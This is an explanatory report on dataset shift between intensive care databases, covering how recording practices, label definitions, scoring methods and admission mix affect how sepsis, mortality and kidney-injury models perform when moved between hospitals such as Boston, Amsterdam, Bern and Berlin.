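# Dataset shift between the electronic health records of different intensive care units

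## ICU records and what dataset shift means

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and they monitor those patients more closely than any other part of a hospital does. The measurements go into electronic health records, which researchers use to build models that estimate a patient's risk of death, kidney injury or sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). A model built on one hospital's records tends to perform worse on another's. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) found that performance generally dropped in this way for all three outcomes, using records from Europe and the United States.

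Such losses result from dataset shift, which means that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between the data used to train a model and the place where clinicians use it. The ICU system that supplied the training data is called the source, and the one that applies the model is called the target.

### What the record holds

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) sorts ICU variables into patient demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, treatments, and auxiliary information such as the type of admission. Most ICUs record some data in each category, but what reaches the database varies considerably between them.

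Vital signs are the clearest example. Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation continuously, but each database keeps a different part of the data. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes values that nurses at a Boston hospital verified about once an hour. The eICU database, from 208 US hospitals, also has nurses' charting, but it adds five-minute medians taken directly from the monitors, which staff did not check (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). HiRID, from Bern, has an entry every two minutes, according to its page on PhysioNet, the repository that distributes most of these databases. SICdb, which Rodemund, Wernly and colleagues assembled in Salzburg, has one every minute (*Harnessing Big Data in Critical Care*, 2024). The maximum heart rate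 over eight hours therefore comes from about eight verified readings in MIMIC-III but up to 480 raw ones in SICdb, where a false reading from a loose electrode can become the maximum.

Laboratory results include a unit and a time, and which tests appear depends on local habit. Three quarters of Salzburg's 17.7 million laboratory readings come from blood gas analysis, which staff repeat many times a day.

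Drug records include both orders and doses that patients actually received. In MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III at the same Boston hospital, one table stores prescriptions and another stores administrations, which nurses confirm by scanning the patient's wristband and the drug. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hospital introduced the scanners between 2014 and 2016, so the second table contains little data for earlier years. The medication table in eICU holds only orders, which don't guarantee that the patient received the drug.

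Labels for sepsis usually depend on cultures, which are samples of blood, urine or other material that a laboratory incubates to see whether microbes grow. Coverage of cultures is very uneven. In eICU, staff entered culture results by hand, and 89% of the hospitals have no culture results.

Admission details include the patient's route into the ICU, the type of unit, and the times of arrival and departure. Timestamps need careful interpretation. Bedside entries in MIMIC-IV have a chart time, when the measurement applied, and a store time, when staff validated it. A model running live could use only what staff had already entered. SICdb counts seconds from the patient's entry into the record system, which can happen before an operation that precedes the ICU stay.

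### From the record to a row of input

A prediction model needs a table with the same columns for every patient. Rockenschaub and colleagues divided each ICU stay into hourly bins and gave each bin 52 features: age, sex, height, weight and 48 that change over time, mostly laboratory tests. They used software to delete biologically implausible values, then put the rest on a common scale.

Most cells are still empty at that point because tests like bilirubin aren't done every hour. The team filled each empty cell with the last observed value, or with the average from the training data if there was no earlier value. They also gave the model indicators, coded 0 or 1, to distinguish measured values from filled-in ones.

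Suppose a nurse draws blood at 02:10, the lactate is 4.1 mmol/l, and the next sample is taken at 09:30. (Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes.) Every row between the two samples contains 4.1, even if the true level has changed. The rows before the first sample contain the average from the training data. If the model is then used at another hospital, the missing value for a patient with no lactate measurement is filled with the average of the patients the model was trained on.

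Londschien and colleagues also summarise the previous 8 or 24 hours with the mean, spread, minimum, maximum and slope of each variable, and the fraction of hours with a measurement, which gives between 100 and 200 inputs. Both designs give the model the observation pattern (when and how often staff measured something) alongside the values. This helps at the hospitals that supplied the training data, because doctors order tests when they are worried, but the pattern also depends on local practice. Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that a model can learn to detect the tests that one hospital's sepsis protocol prescribes, and such a model will do worse where the protocol differs.

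Both teams used ricu, a software package that maps each database's own codes onto shared clinical concepts. This makes names and units consistent, but it can't add measurements that a hospital never took or never stored.

### The main research databases

Six databases recur throughout research on moving models between ICUs.

| Database | Place | Years | Stays | Recording system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
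| MIMIC-III | Boston, US | 2001–2012 | 53,423 (adults) | CareVue, then MetaVision |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, US | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | MetaVision |
| eICU | 208 hospitals, US | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | eCareManager |
| HiRID | Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,905 | GE Centricity Critical Care |
| AmsterdamUMCdb, first release | Amsterdam, Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 23,106 | MetaVision |
| AmsterdamUMCdb, 2026 release | Amsterdam, Netherlands | 2003–2023 | about 78,000 | MetaVision and Epic |
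| SICdb | Salzburg, Austria | 2013–2021 | 27,386 | MetaVision |

The figures for MIMIC-III, eICU and SICdb come from the papers that introduced them. For MIMIC-IV, the years come from its PhysioNet page, and the number of stays, as of version 3.0, comes from *M3*, a paper on querying clinical data with language models. *A guide to sharing open healthcare data* gives the number of admissions in HiRID and in the first Amsterdam release, and *RMS*, a paper on monitoring patients' breathing, names Bern's recording system. The larger Amsterdam release appears in Amsterdam UMC's *How to reuse data* (2026), but nearly all published work on Amsterdam data has used the smaller one.

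Published studies rarely use every stay, so two papers on eICU may not describe exactly the same patients. Londschien and colleagues have 188,257 stays from eICU, while Rockenschaub and colleagues kept 182,774 after exclusions. Definitions of intensive care also differ between the databases. The eICU, Amsterdam and Salzburg databases include step-down or high-dependency beds.

External validation means testing a model on data from a place whose data was not used to train it. Training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV is not external validation, because both databases come from the same Boston hospital. They also overlap from 2008 to 2012, and the curators gave every patient a new identifier in MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot match patients to remove the duplicates. For studies that span the periods of both databases, the curators published a subset of MIMIC-III, recorded in the older CareVue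 system, that contains only patients absent from MIMIC-IV. The Boston hospital did not take part in the eICU programme, so a model trained on either MIMIC database can be externally validated on eICU, and vice versa.

### Sepsis labels and measures of performance

Death is easy to read from a record. Sepsis is not, and researchers compute it.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. Sepsis-3, the definition that an international group published in 2016, describes sepsis as organ dysfunction due to infection. Researchers identify it in a database by a suspected infection together with a SOFA rise of at least 2 points. Suspected infection also has to be computed from the records, usually from antibiotics and a culture close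 together in time, though Rockenschaub and colleagues had to use antibiotics alone in HiRID and eICU.

This report uses two measures of model performance, AUROC and calibration. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk of death, about 20 in 100 should die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if its predicted risks are all twice as high as they should be.

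### The formal types of shift

Write X for a patient's inputs and Y for the recorded outcome. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(X) is how common each kind of patient is, P(Y | X) is the risk for a patient with given inputs, and P(Y) is how common the outcome is overall.

In covariate shift, P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, target patients may be older than source patients, but a patient of a given age and condition has the same risk in both. In concept shift, P(Y | X) differs, so the probability of the recorded outcome is different for the same inputs. New treatment protocols can cause this.

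A shift in outcome frequency is a difference in P(Y), but papers name and define it differently. Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, uses "prior probability shift" for any such difference. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, call it "label shift" and add the condition that P(X | Y) stays fixed. If the outcome is death, this condition means that patients who die look the same at both sites but make up a larger share of patients at one.

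In an invented example, a model's only input is whether lactate is high. It has learned the source's risks exactly, which are 30% with high lactate and 5% without. Hospitals then use it unchanged at three targets.

| Site | Share with high lactate | Risk of death, high lactate | Risk of death, normal lactate | Deaths overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.72 |
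| Target with covariate shift | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25% | 0.61 |
| Target with label shift | 24% | 49% | 11% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Target with concept shift | 20% | 20% | 7.5% | 10% | 0.61 |

Under covariate shift, AUROC falls even though every predicted risk is still correct. Most patients now have high lactate, so the model has little to distinguish them by. Retraining the model on lactate alone could not improve its AUROC.

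Label shift has the opposite effect. By Bayes' rule, doubling the death rate from 10% to 20% multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same factor:

(0.20 / 0.80) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change, but it predicts a 30% risk of death in a group where 49% die. Because P(Y | X) has changed, label shift in the strict sense is also a case of concept shift, though an unusually simple one that a single correction to the odds would fix.

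At the last target, the share of patients with high lactate and the death rate are both unchanged, so comparing them would reveal no shift, even though the model is wrong for both lactate groups. Its AUROC is 0.61, the same as at the first target, where it is wrong for neither group, so a fall in AUROC alone can't identify the cause.

Two real ICUs seldom differ by only one type of shift. Butler and colleagues consider joint shifts, in which several parts of P(X, Y) change together, to be more common than not in healthcare. They use "concept shift" only for cases where P(X) stays the same, which will hardly ever be true of two ICUs, so the looser usage, which allows P(X) to change too, is more practical.

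### Selection and recording

The scheme above takes X and Y as given. But a database covers only some of the patients, and it stores readings and labels, which are not the same thing as the patients' true condition. Write x* and y* for a patient's true state and true outcome. What a site's database contains is then, up to a constant,

P(X, Y) ∝ Σ P(x*, y*) · P(selected | x*, y*) · P(X, Y | x*, y*)

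where the sum runs over all true states. The first factor describes the population, the second who gets into the data, and the third how a true state becomes a recorded one. Each can differ between hospitals.

SICdb, the database from Salzburg's university hospital, is an example of selection. It leaves out an ICU for patients with internal medical conditions and those recovering from non-surgical heart procedures. The reason was technical, as the unit's record system was incompatible. Rodemund and colleagues caution that surgical and trauma patients may therefore be overrepresented. A model trained on SICdb learns from few of the omitted unit's patients. Whether this counts as covariate or concept shift depends on the model's inputs. If selection depends only on those inputs, P(Y | X) stays the same. If medical patients run different risks from surgical patients with the same inputs, and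 no input separates the two groups, P(Y | X) changes as well.

The label for circulatory failure used by Londschien and colleagues shows how recording can affect P(Y). A patient has circulatory failure when lactate is above 2 mmol/l and mean arterial pressure is either below 65 mmHg or needs treatment to keep it up. An hour counts as free of failure only if staff measured both lactate and pressure and found both normal. Two Chinese databases in the study, one of children and one of patients with infections, contain very few usable pressure readings. Under the original rule, almost every labelled hour in them would have been positive, because drug treatment can establish failure without a pressure reading, but ruling it out requires one. The team therefore counted missing pressures as normal in those two databases, which changed P(Y) greatly even though the patients' circulation was the same.

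Definitions also change over time. Butler and colleagues treat this as a separate category and cite the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction and so changed the labels of patients whose illness was the same.

Fernández-Narro measured dataset shift around a recording change inside a single hospital. The researchers trained separate models to predict death in hospital for each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019, using demographics and billing codes, and tested each on every other year. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the US switch from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Models performed worse when tested on data from the other side of the switch, even though the researchers had first mapped both sets of codes onto common chapters. The result is an association, and admission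 years are known only to within a year. A change of codes would also have less effect on models built on vital signs.

The type of dataset shift affects how to correct a loss in performance. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different. Investigators see that the input distributions also differ, diagnose covariate shift, and reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones. Performance barely improves because the two hospitals' monitors still give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

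## Measuring how much a model loses at a new site

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital because the model fits the patients there poorly, because those patients are harder to tell apart, because the test was small, or because of how the analysts scored the predictions. Analysts can separate most of these explanations in six steps: freezing the model, scoring it on held-out source data, scoring it on target data, training a comparison model on target data alone, checking calibration, and counting alarms.

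### Freezing the model and scoring it at both sites

A frozen model stays as it was before anyone looked at target data. The whole pipeline is frozen: the fitted weights, the averages that fill in missing values, the constants that put each variable on a common scale, any recalibration curve, and the alarm threshold. If analysts recompute the averages from target patients, they have already adapted the model slightly, and a hospital can no longer use its score to estimate how the model would perform if installed unchanged.

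The held-out source score comes from patients the developers kept out of training. Flexible models fit some chance patterns in their training data, so they do worse on new patients, even in the same unit. Using held-out patients as the baseline keeps this overfitting out of the measured loss. Ideally, all stays of one patient go on the same side of the split, but HiRID has identifiers only for stays, so a readmitted patient can end up on both sides, which would raise the source score and exaggerate the loss.

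The analysts then score the frozen model on target patients, with the same exclusions and the same scoring method. The difference between the two AUROCs is the apparent loss, and part of it may be chance. To allow for chance in a systematic review, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, used Hanley's formula for the standard error of an AUROC. For an AUROC of A, from n₁ patients with the outcome and n₀ without it, the formula is

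SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and finds an AUROC of 0.75. The standard error is 0.041, so the 95% interval extends about 0.08 either way, and the test can't reliably detect a loss of 0.05. With 10,000 patients and 500 cases, the interval extends 0.025 either way. This calculation assumes one prediction per patient. Hourly predictions for the same patient aren't independent, so analysts can estimate the interval by resampling whole patients instead.

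### Training a comparison model on target data

Neither score measures how well any model could do on the hospital's patients, so analysts train a new model on target data alone, with the same inputs and method, and score it on the same target test patients.

Write A(S→T) for the AUROC of a source-trained model on target patients, and likewise for the other combinations. The apparent loss then splits into two parts:

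A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the task is at the target. The second is the transfer gap, the performance a hospital loses by importing a model instead of training its own.

Rockenschaub and colleagues give an example in which an easier task at the new site hid the loss from transfer. Their sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV. A model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 there, so the transfer gap was 0.055. The eICU model's AUROC still rose because the task was easier on MIMIC-IV.

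In the opposite transfer, from MIMIC-IV to eICU, AUROC fell much more, from 0.824 to 0.716, an apparent loss of 0.108. But a model trained on eICU reached only 0.753, so the transfer gap was 0.037, smaller than in the transfer that had looked safe. The invented covariate shift in the previous section is the extreme case, in which AUROC fell but there was no transfer gap.

If a model trained at the new site performs well, that also shows the site's data are good enough for the task. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models, developed on data from many hospitals, that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They performed much worse at one new site, but models built there with the same method and data elements performed very well. The drop was probably due to the outcome being predicted, since a child's move to the ICU depends partly on local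 beds, staffing and protocols.

A model trained on the target site's own data is a weaker benchmark when that site has little data. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a kidney injury model on MIMIC-IV, from Boston, that scored 0.907 in Amsterdam, while the local model scored 0.887. The local model was at a disadvantage because Amsterdam had about 20,000 eligible stays for this task and Boston had 66,000. A hospital that measured only the transfer gap could not tell whether a model better than the imported one was possible. Training on the source and local data together can give a better idea of what is achievable. For sepsis in Amsterdam, the local model scored 0.780, and a model trained on all four databases, including Amsterdam's, scored 0.811.

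*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and also found that external models were useful only where local data were scarce or unavailable.

### Checking calibration and counting alarms

AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so analysts check calibration separately, grouping patients at the new site by predicted risk. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on three databases and tested them on the fourth. The models often overestimated risk, even when they ranked patients about as well as the best model trained on a single database.

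This check has to come before any recalibration at the target. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a curve that never decreases from the model's score to the observed frequency. A curve that developers fitted at the source is part of the frozen model, but if analysts fit one at the target, they are repairing the model, and the result no longer describes the frozen model.

Alarm counts show how the ranking affects staff workload. Analysts can keep the threshold from the source site, which gives the alarm rate on the first day of use, or they can choose a threshold at each site that catches the same share of cases. The second method makes workload comparable across sites, but it needs outcome labels from the target site, which a hospital may not have when it installs the model.

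### From Boston to Berlin

Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, ran most of these checks on a large scale. They took models that Rockenschaub's team had trained on MIMIC-IV and applied them, without retraining, to records from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. The models are temporal convolutional networks, a type of neural network that passes filters along a patient's hourly measurements. Every hour, they estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within the next six hours.

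The Berlin dataset, BerlinICU, covers eight ICUs on two campuses from 2012 to 2021. The researchers started with 60,332 stays. They excluded children, stays outside intensive care, stays with less than six hours of data or a gap of at least 12 hours, and patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission. This left 40,132 stays by 36,872 patients. The researchers also ignored any data after the seventh day.

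Sepsis occurred in 4,134 of the stays, or 10.3%, compared with 5.6% in MIMIC-IV. Berlin had no culture data, so the team inferred suspected infection from antibiotics alone. In Berlin, 43% of patients received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, compared with 13% in Boston. Among patients with sepsis, the shares were 83% and 33%.

AUROC fell from 0.84 on held-out Boston patients to 0.67 in Berlin. The 95% intervals extend only 0.01 either way, so chance can't explain the fall. The higher frequency of sepsis can't explain it by itself either, since label shift leaves AUROC unchanged. But Do and colleagues report no model trained on Berlin data, so it is unclear how much of the 0.17 drop is a transfer gap and how much reflects a harder task or noisier labels.

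The alarm counts are more worrying than the AUROC. The team compared the sites at 80% sensitivity and counted one alarm for each hour in which the predicted risk exceeded the threshold.

| Alarms per patient-hour | MIMIC-IV | BerlinICU |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Patients without sepsis | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Patients with sepsis, 4-hour silencing | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Patients without sepsis, 4-hour silencing | 0.06 | 0.14 |

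A patient without sepsis would set off about six alarms a day in Boston and 13 in Berlin. Silencing further alarms for four hours after each one lowers both numbers but leaves their ratio much the same. With silencing, staff on a ward with 20 such patients would get about 29 false alarms a day in Boston and 67 in Berlin.

The team also calculated net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the share of true ones:

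net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, N is the number of predictions, and t is the risk at which staff would want an alarm. With t at 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. Net benefit was modest at low values of t in Boston and limited in Berlin.

Do and colleagues describe the predictions as reasonably calibrated in Berlin, with Brier scores between 0.04 and 0.09 depending on how they scored the model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. But they had first recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression on other Berlin patients, so the scores are weak evidence of how well calibrated the frozen model's risks would be at the bedside. A Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is, and predicting 10.3% for every Berlin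 patient would give about 0.09.

### How the scoring method changes the loss

Anyone who computes an AUROC for an hourly model has to decide which hours to compare. Do and colleagues applied three common methods to the same predictions.

- Fixed-horizon evaluation takes one prediction per patient, at a set time before sepsis begins, here six hours.
- Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest predicted risk before onset.
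- Continuous evaluation uses every hour before onset. Hours within six hours of onset count as positive and all others as negative, with weights to stop long stays from dominating.

All three need an end point for patients who never develop sepsis. One option is their last recorded hour, at discharge or on day seven. The other is onset matching, in which analysts pair each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen patient who developed it, and set the end point at the same number of hours after admission as that patient's onset.

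Under continuous evaluation, the model's AUROC was 0.17 lower in Berlin than in Boston without matching, and 0.11 lower with matching. The model and the patients were the same in both comparisons. The whole difference came from Boston, where matching lowered the AUROC by 0.06.

| Scoring method | Effect of matching on AUROC, Boston | Effect of matching on AUROC, Berlin | Effect on apparent loss |
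|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | −0.06 | about 0 | 0.06 smaller |
| Fixed horizon | −0.14 | about 0 | 0.14 smaller |
| Peak score | +0.04 | +0.08 | 0.04 smaller |

The fixed-horizon result is the most sensitive to matching. Without matching, AUROC fell from slightly above 0.84 in Boston to 0.61 in Berlin, a loss of more than 0.23. Matching removes more than half of that loss.

The Boston figures came out this way because patients without sepsis are usually stable just before they leave. If the test uses their last hours, the model only has to tell someone ready for discharge from someone about to become septic. Matching replaces those hours with earlier ones, when both patients were still acutely ill.

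Peak scores have a different problem because longer stays give patients more chances to reach a high score. If patients without sepsis each had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold every hour, independently of other hours, 11% would cross it within 12 hours and 38% within 48. Long stays among patients without sepsis therefore lower the AUROC, and matching raises it again. The direction of this effect depends on which patients are excluded, though. When the team took the peak only from the final hours and dropped patients whose stays were too short for that window, matching lowered the Boston AUROC.

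Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching, because staff monitor patients from admission to discharge and don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. That is a good reason to use it for judging a model's usefulness on the ward, but it is less convincing for measuring the loss between two sites, since part of the difference may come from how easy the hours before discharge are to classify at each hospital. Scoring a model both with and without matching requires no retraining, so researchers have little reason to report only one score.

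The team also varied the prediction horizon, up to 100 hours before onset. A model that recognises early sepsis should have little evidence to use four days ahead. At long horizons, the model's AUROC fell towards 0.5 in Berlin but stayed higher in Boston. The model may have learned general signs of poor health, or practices at the Boston hospital, that raised its score there without helping it recognise sepsis. A simpler logistic regression, which had done worse than the neural networks in every Boston test, matched or beat them at some horizons in Berlin.

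### Earlier transfers between research databases

The Berlin study followed two larger comparisons. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, trained sepsis models on databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland and tested each model on the other databases. The 2023 journal version covers 136,478 admissions in four databases. The average AUROC was 0.846 on the database a model was trained on and 0.761 on the others. Both averages cover the same four databases, so differences in difficulty between databases do not account for the transfer gap of 0.085.

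The average of 0.761 comes from combining models. For each target database, the team ran the models trained on the other databases and used the highest risk that any of them predicted at each hour. This did at least as well as the best single model, which nobody could have identified beforehand, so a hospital importing one model should expect a loss at least as large. Fine-tuning on 10% of the target's data raised the average to 0.807, recovering about half the gap.

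Moor and colleagues allowed one alarm per stay, when the score first crossed the threshold, which makes theirs a peak-type evaluation. In the 2021 version, at 80% sensitivity, 39% of alarms were correct at the training site and 29% elsewhere. Alarms came 3.7 hours before onset at the training site and 1.75 hours before onset elsewhere. The team also resampled the test patients so that 17% had sepsis. If 5.6% had sepsis, as in the MIMIC-IV data above, only 16% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, even at the training site.

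Rockenschaub and colleagues then tested every pairing of four databases for death, kidney injury and sepsis. These are the sepsis AUROCs for the type of network later used in Berlin. (The eICU figures differ slightly from the example above because the team's discussion and full results don't quite agree.)

| Trained on | Tested on Amsterdam | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
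|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| HiRID | 0.689 | 0.795 | 0.625 | 0.685 |
| eICU | 0.709 | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.716 | 0.824 |

Comparing values along a row gives the apparent loss, and comparing them down a column gives the transfer gap. Every imported model did worse than the local one. American models did better at new sites than European ones, but they also had far more training data. Amsterdam contributed 764 sepsis cases and eICU 5,835. The team suggests another explanation, that European units admit sicker patients and models trained there don't generalise to milder cases. The results in the table fit either explanation. Models trained on three databases together did about as well as those trained on the best single source, and methods designed to help models generalise didn't consistently improve performance.

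Kidney injury produced the largest losses. With a different type of network, the Amsterdam model scored 0.885 on Amsterdam data, 0.675 on eICU and 0.645 on HiRID. The apparent loss was larger on HiRID (0.240) than on eICU (0.210). But models trained locally reached 0.875 on eICU and 0.826 on HiRID, so the transfer gap was larger on eICU (0.200) than on HiRID (0.181).

### Why the average published loss is smaller

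The systematic review by Rockenschaub and colleagues found a much smaller loss. It covers 572 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration in ICU patients, all published before mid-December 2023. Only 84 included external validation, and 82 of those reported AUROC. On average AUROC fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.052. An earlier version, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2023), *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reported the same average from 355 studies, 39 of which included external validation.

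The results behind the average range from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. About half were losses of more than 0.05, and 5.5% were gains of more than 0.05. Gains that large probably occurred because the new patients were easier to rank, as in the transfer from eICU to MIMIC-IV. In the average, they offset real losses elsewhere. The reviewers also chose a statistical model that gives extreme results less weight, so the worst failures have little effect on the average.

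The choice of databases probably matters more. MIMIC or eICU appeared in 70 of the 84 validated studies, and 36 used no other databases. Models also transfer better between these two than between any other pair. In the four-database study, the six transfers between MIMIC-IV and eICU across all three outcomes have an average apparent loss of 0.035, using the same type of network as in the table. The other 30 transfers, all involving a European database, average 0.11. The close match between 0.035 and the review's 0.037 may be partly luck, since the review mixes many outcomes and methods, but 0.11 is so much larger that 0.037 is not a good estimate of the loss to expect at a European hospital.

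Selection may further lower the reported loss in performance. Researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it with other hospitals in mind, and the models in the 488 studies without external validation could lose more at a new site.

AUROC can also understate how much less useful a model becomes at a new site. The reviewers cite a 2019 sepsis prediction competition that tested models on a hospital the entrants had never seen. AUROC fell only mildly there, but on a measure that rewarded timely alarms and penalised late or false ones, the models scored worse than a system that never raised an alarm.

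## Comparing the mix of surgical and medical admissions

A model may do worse at a new hospital because the hospital admits different patients. Some ICUs mostly treat people recovering from planned operations, while others mostly treat people with acute illnesses such as pneumonia or heart failure. The admission mix, meaning the shares of elective (planned) surgical, emergency surgical and medical patients, varies widely between the research databases. It can change a model's overall results even when the model works as well as before for each type of patient.

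### Shares in the research databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues counted admission types in their four databases after harmonising the data with ricu.

| Database | Surgical | Medical | Other | Stays of unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 72% | 21% | 6% | 1,069 |
| MIMIC-IV | 34% | 65% | 1% | 0 |
| eICU | 19% | 79% | 3% | 11,631 |
| HiRID | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | all |

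The percentages leave out stays of unknown type, which makes little difference. Including them would lower Amsterdam's surgical share to 68%.

The definition of "surgical" matters more because it differs between databases. In its early 2021 version, ricu's dictionary of clinical concepts, *concept dict*, had two rules. For MIMIC-III it used the hospital service responsible for the patient, so patients under trauma, orthopaedics or neurosurgery counted as surgical even without an operation. Urology and gynaecology patients counted as "other", even after an operation. For eICU it used the admission diagnosis, which staff chose from a menu with separate branches for operative and non-operative conditions. PhysioNet's *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo 2.0* shows that the menu also included a question about whether the patient came from the operating room or went there within four hours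 of admission.

Under these rules, a patient with a head injury who never needs an operation could be classified as surgical in Boston and medical in eICU. If MIMIC-IV used the same rule as MIMIC-III, part of the gap between 34% and 19% may therefore come from differences in coding.

HiRID has no admission diagnoses, according to the documentation for the ricu package from its developer, eth-mds. So researchers who move a model to or from Bern can't use the public data to compare the mix of surgical and medical admissions.

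### Two counts of the same hospital

In *Application of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology*, Williams, Edinburgh and colleagues (2024) classified 40.6% of the Amsterdam admissions as elective surgical, 9.6% as emergency surgical and 49.8% as medical. That makes 50% surgical, compared with 72% in the harmonised data, even though both teams used the same release of the database.

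Exclusions explain some of the gap. Williams and colleagues left out 4,620 admissions to the high-dependency unit, which reduced their sample to 18,221. Rockenschaub's team kept 20,636 stays, so it must have included at least 2,000 from that unit. But even if all 4,620 had been surgical, adding them back would raise the surgical share to only 60%.

The rest probably comes from classifying patients by specialty instead of by type of admission. The Williams team also listed the specialty responsible for each patient, and cardiothoracic surgery accounts for 40.4% of admissions. Adding the other surgical specialties, including urology and gynaecology, brings the share to 64%, or 68% without the 1,121 patients listed only as coming from another ICU. At least 2,500 patients were therefore under a surgical specialty but counted as medical admissions. These might include trauma patients who needed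 observation but no operation. The 2021 ricu dictionary can't be used to check this explanation because it has no Amsterdam rule for admission type, but a later rule based on specialty would account for most of the gap.

The sepsis rate among surgical patients also depends on the definition used. Defining surgical patients by type of admission, 7% of Amsterdam's had sepsis when they arrived, compared with 17% when defining them by specialty. No elective patient counted as septic on arrival, partly because the team classified antibiotics on the first day after planned surgery as preventive. If two hospitals used different definitions, their surgical patients would appear to have very different risks of sepsis for no clinical reason.

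The mix also depends on the prediction task. Moor and colleagues' Amsterdam sample was 80% surgical and 15% medical after they excluded patients whose sepsis began before the fourth hour in the ICU. This exclusion probably removed mostly medical patients, since in the Williams data 87% of the patients who arrived with sepsis were medical.

Mortality in Amsterdam varies in the same way: 5% in Moor's sample, 12.5% in Williams's and 15.8% in the sample Rockenschaub's team used to predict death. The last sample has only 10,535 stays because the model made its prediction after 24 hours in the ICU. Half of all Amsterdam stays last 24 hours or less, and many of the patients who leave that early are probably recovering from routine surgery. To compare the hospitals fairly, analysts need to apply one definition of admission type at both and count the patients who remain after all exclusions.

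### Why the same readings can carry a different risk

After planned heart surgery, patients routinely arrive in the ICU on a ventilator and vasopressors, and most need them only briefly. A medical patient who needs both usually has failing lungs and circulation, and is much more likely to die. The two patients can still have similar readings and the same SOFA score, because SOFA gives points for vasopressors and for poor oxygen levels on a ventilator.

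The samples used by Moor and colleagues show this pattern.

| | Amsterdam | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical admissions | 80% | 38% | 19% |
| Median SOFA at the start | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Patients on a ventilator | 66% | 45% | 43% |
| Patients on vasopressors | 50% | 26% | 12% |
| Deaths | 5% | 8% | 7% |

Amsterdam's patients look the sickest on every measure of organ support but had the lowest mortality. This may be partly because the Amsterdam records end when patients leave the ICU, so they could miss later deaths in hospital.

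A comparison within Amsterdam avoids that problem. In the Williams data, 8,352 admissions involved no antibiotics other than preventive ones, and more than half of these were for elective surgery. Staff gave vasopressors to 62% of this group, and 5.4% died in the ICU. Among the 3,270 admissions for sepsis without shock, fewer patients received vasopressors (52%), but 11.4% died. Infection also differs between these groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery. But it shows that vasopressors are a poor guide to risk unless a model also includes the reason the patient needed them.

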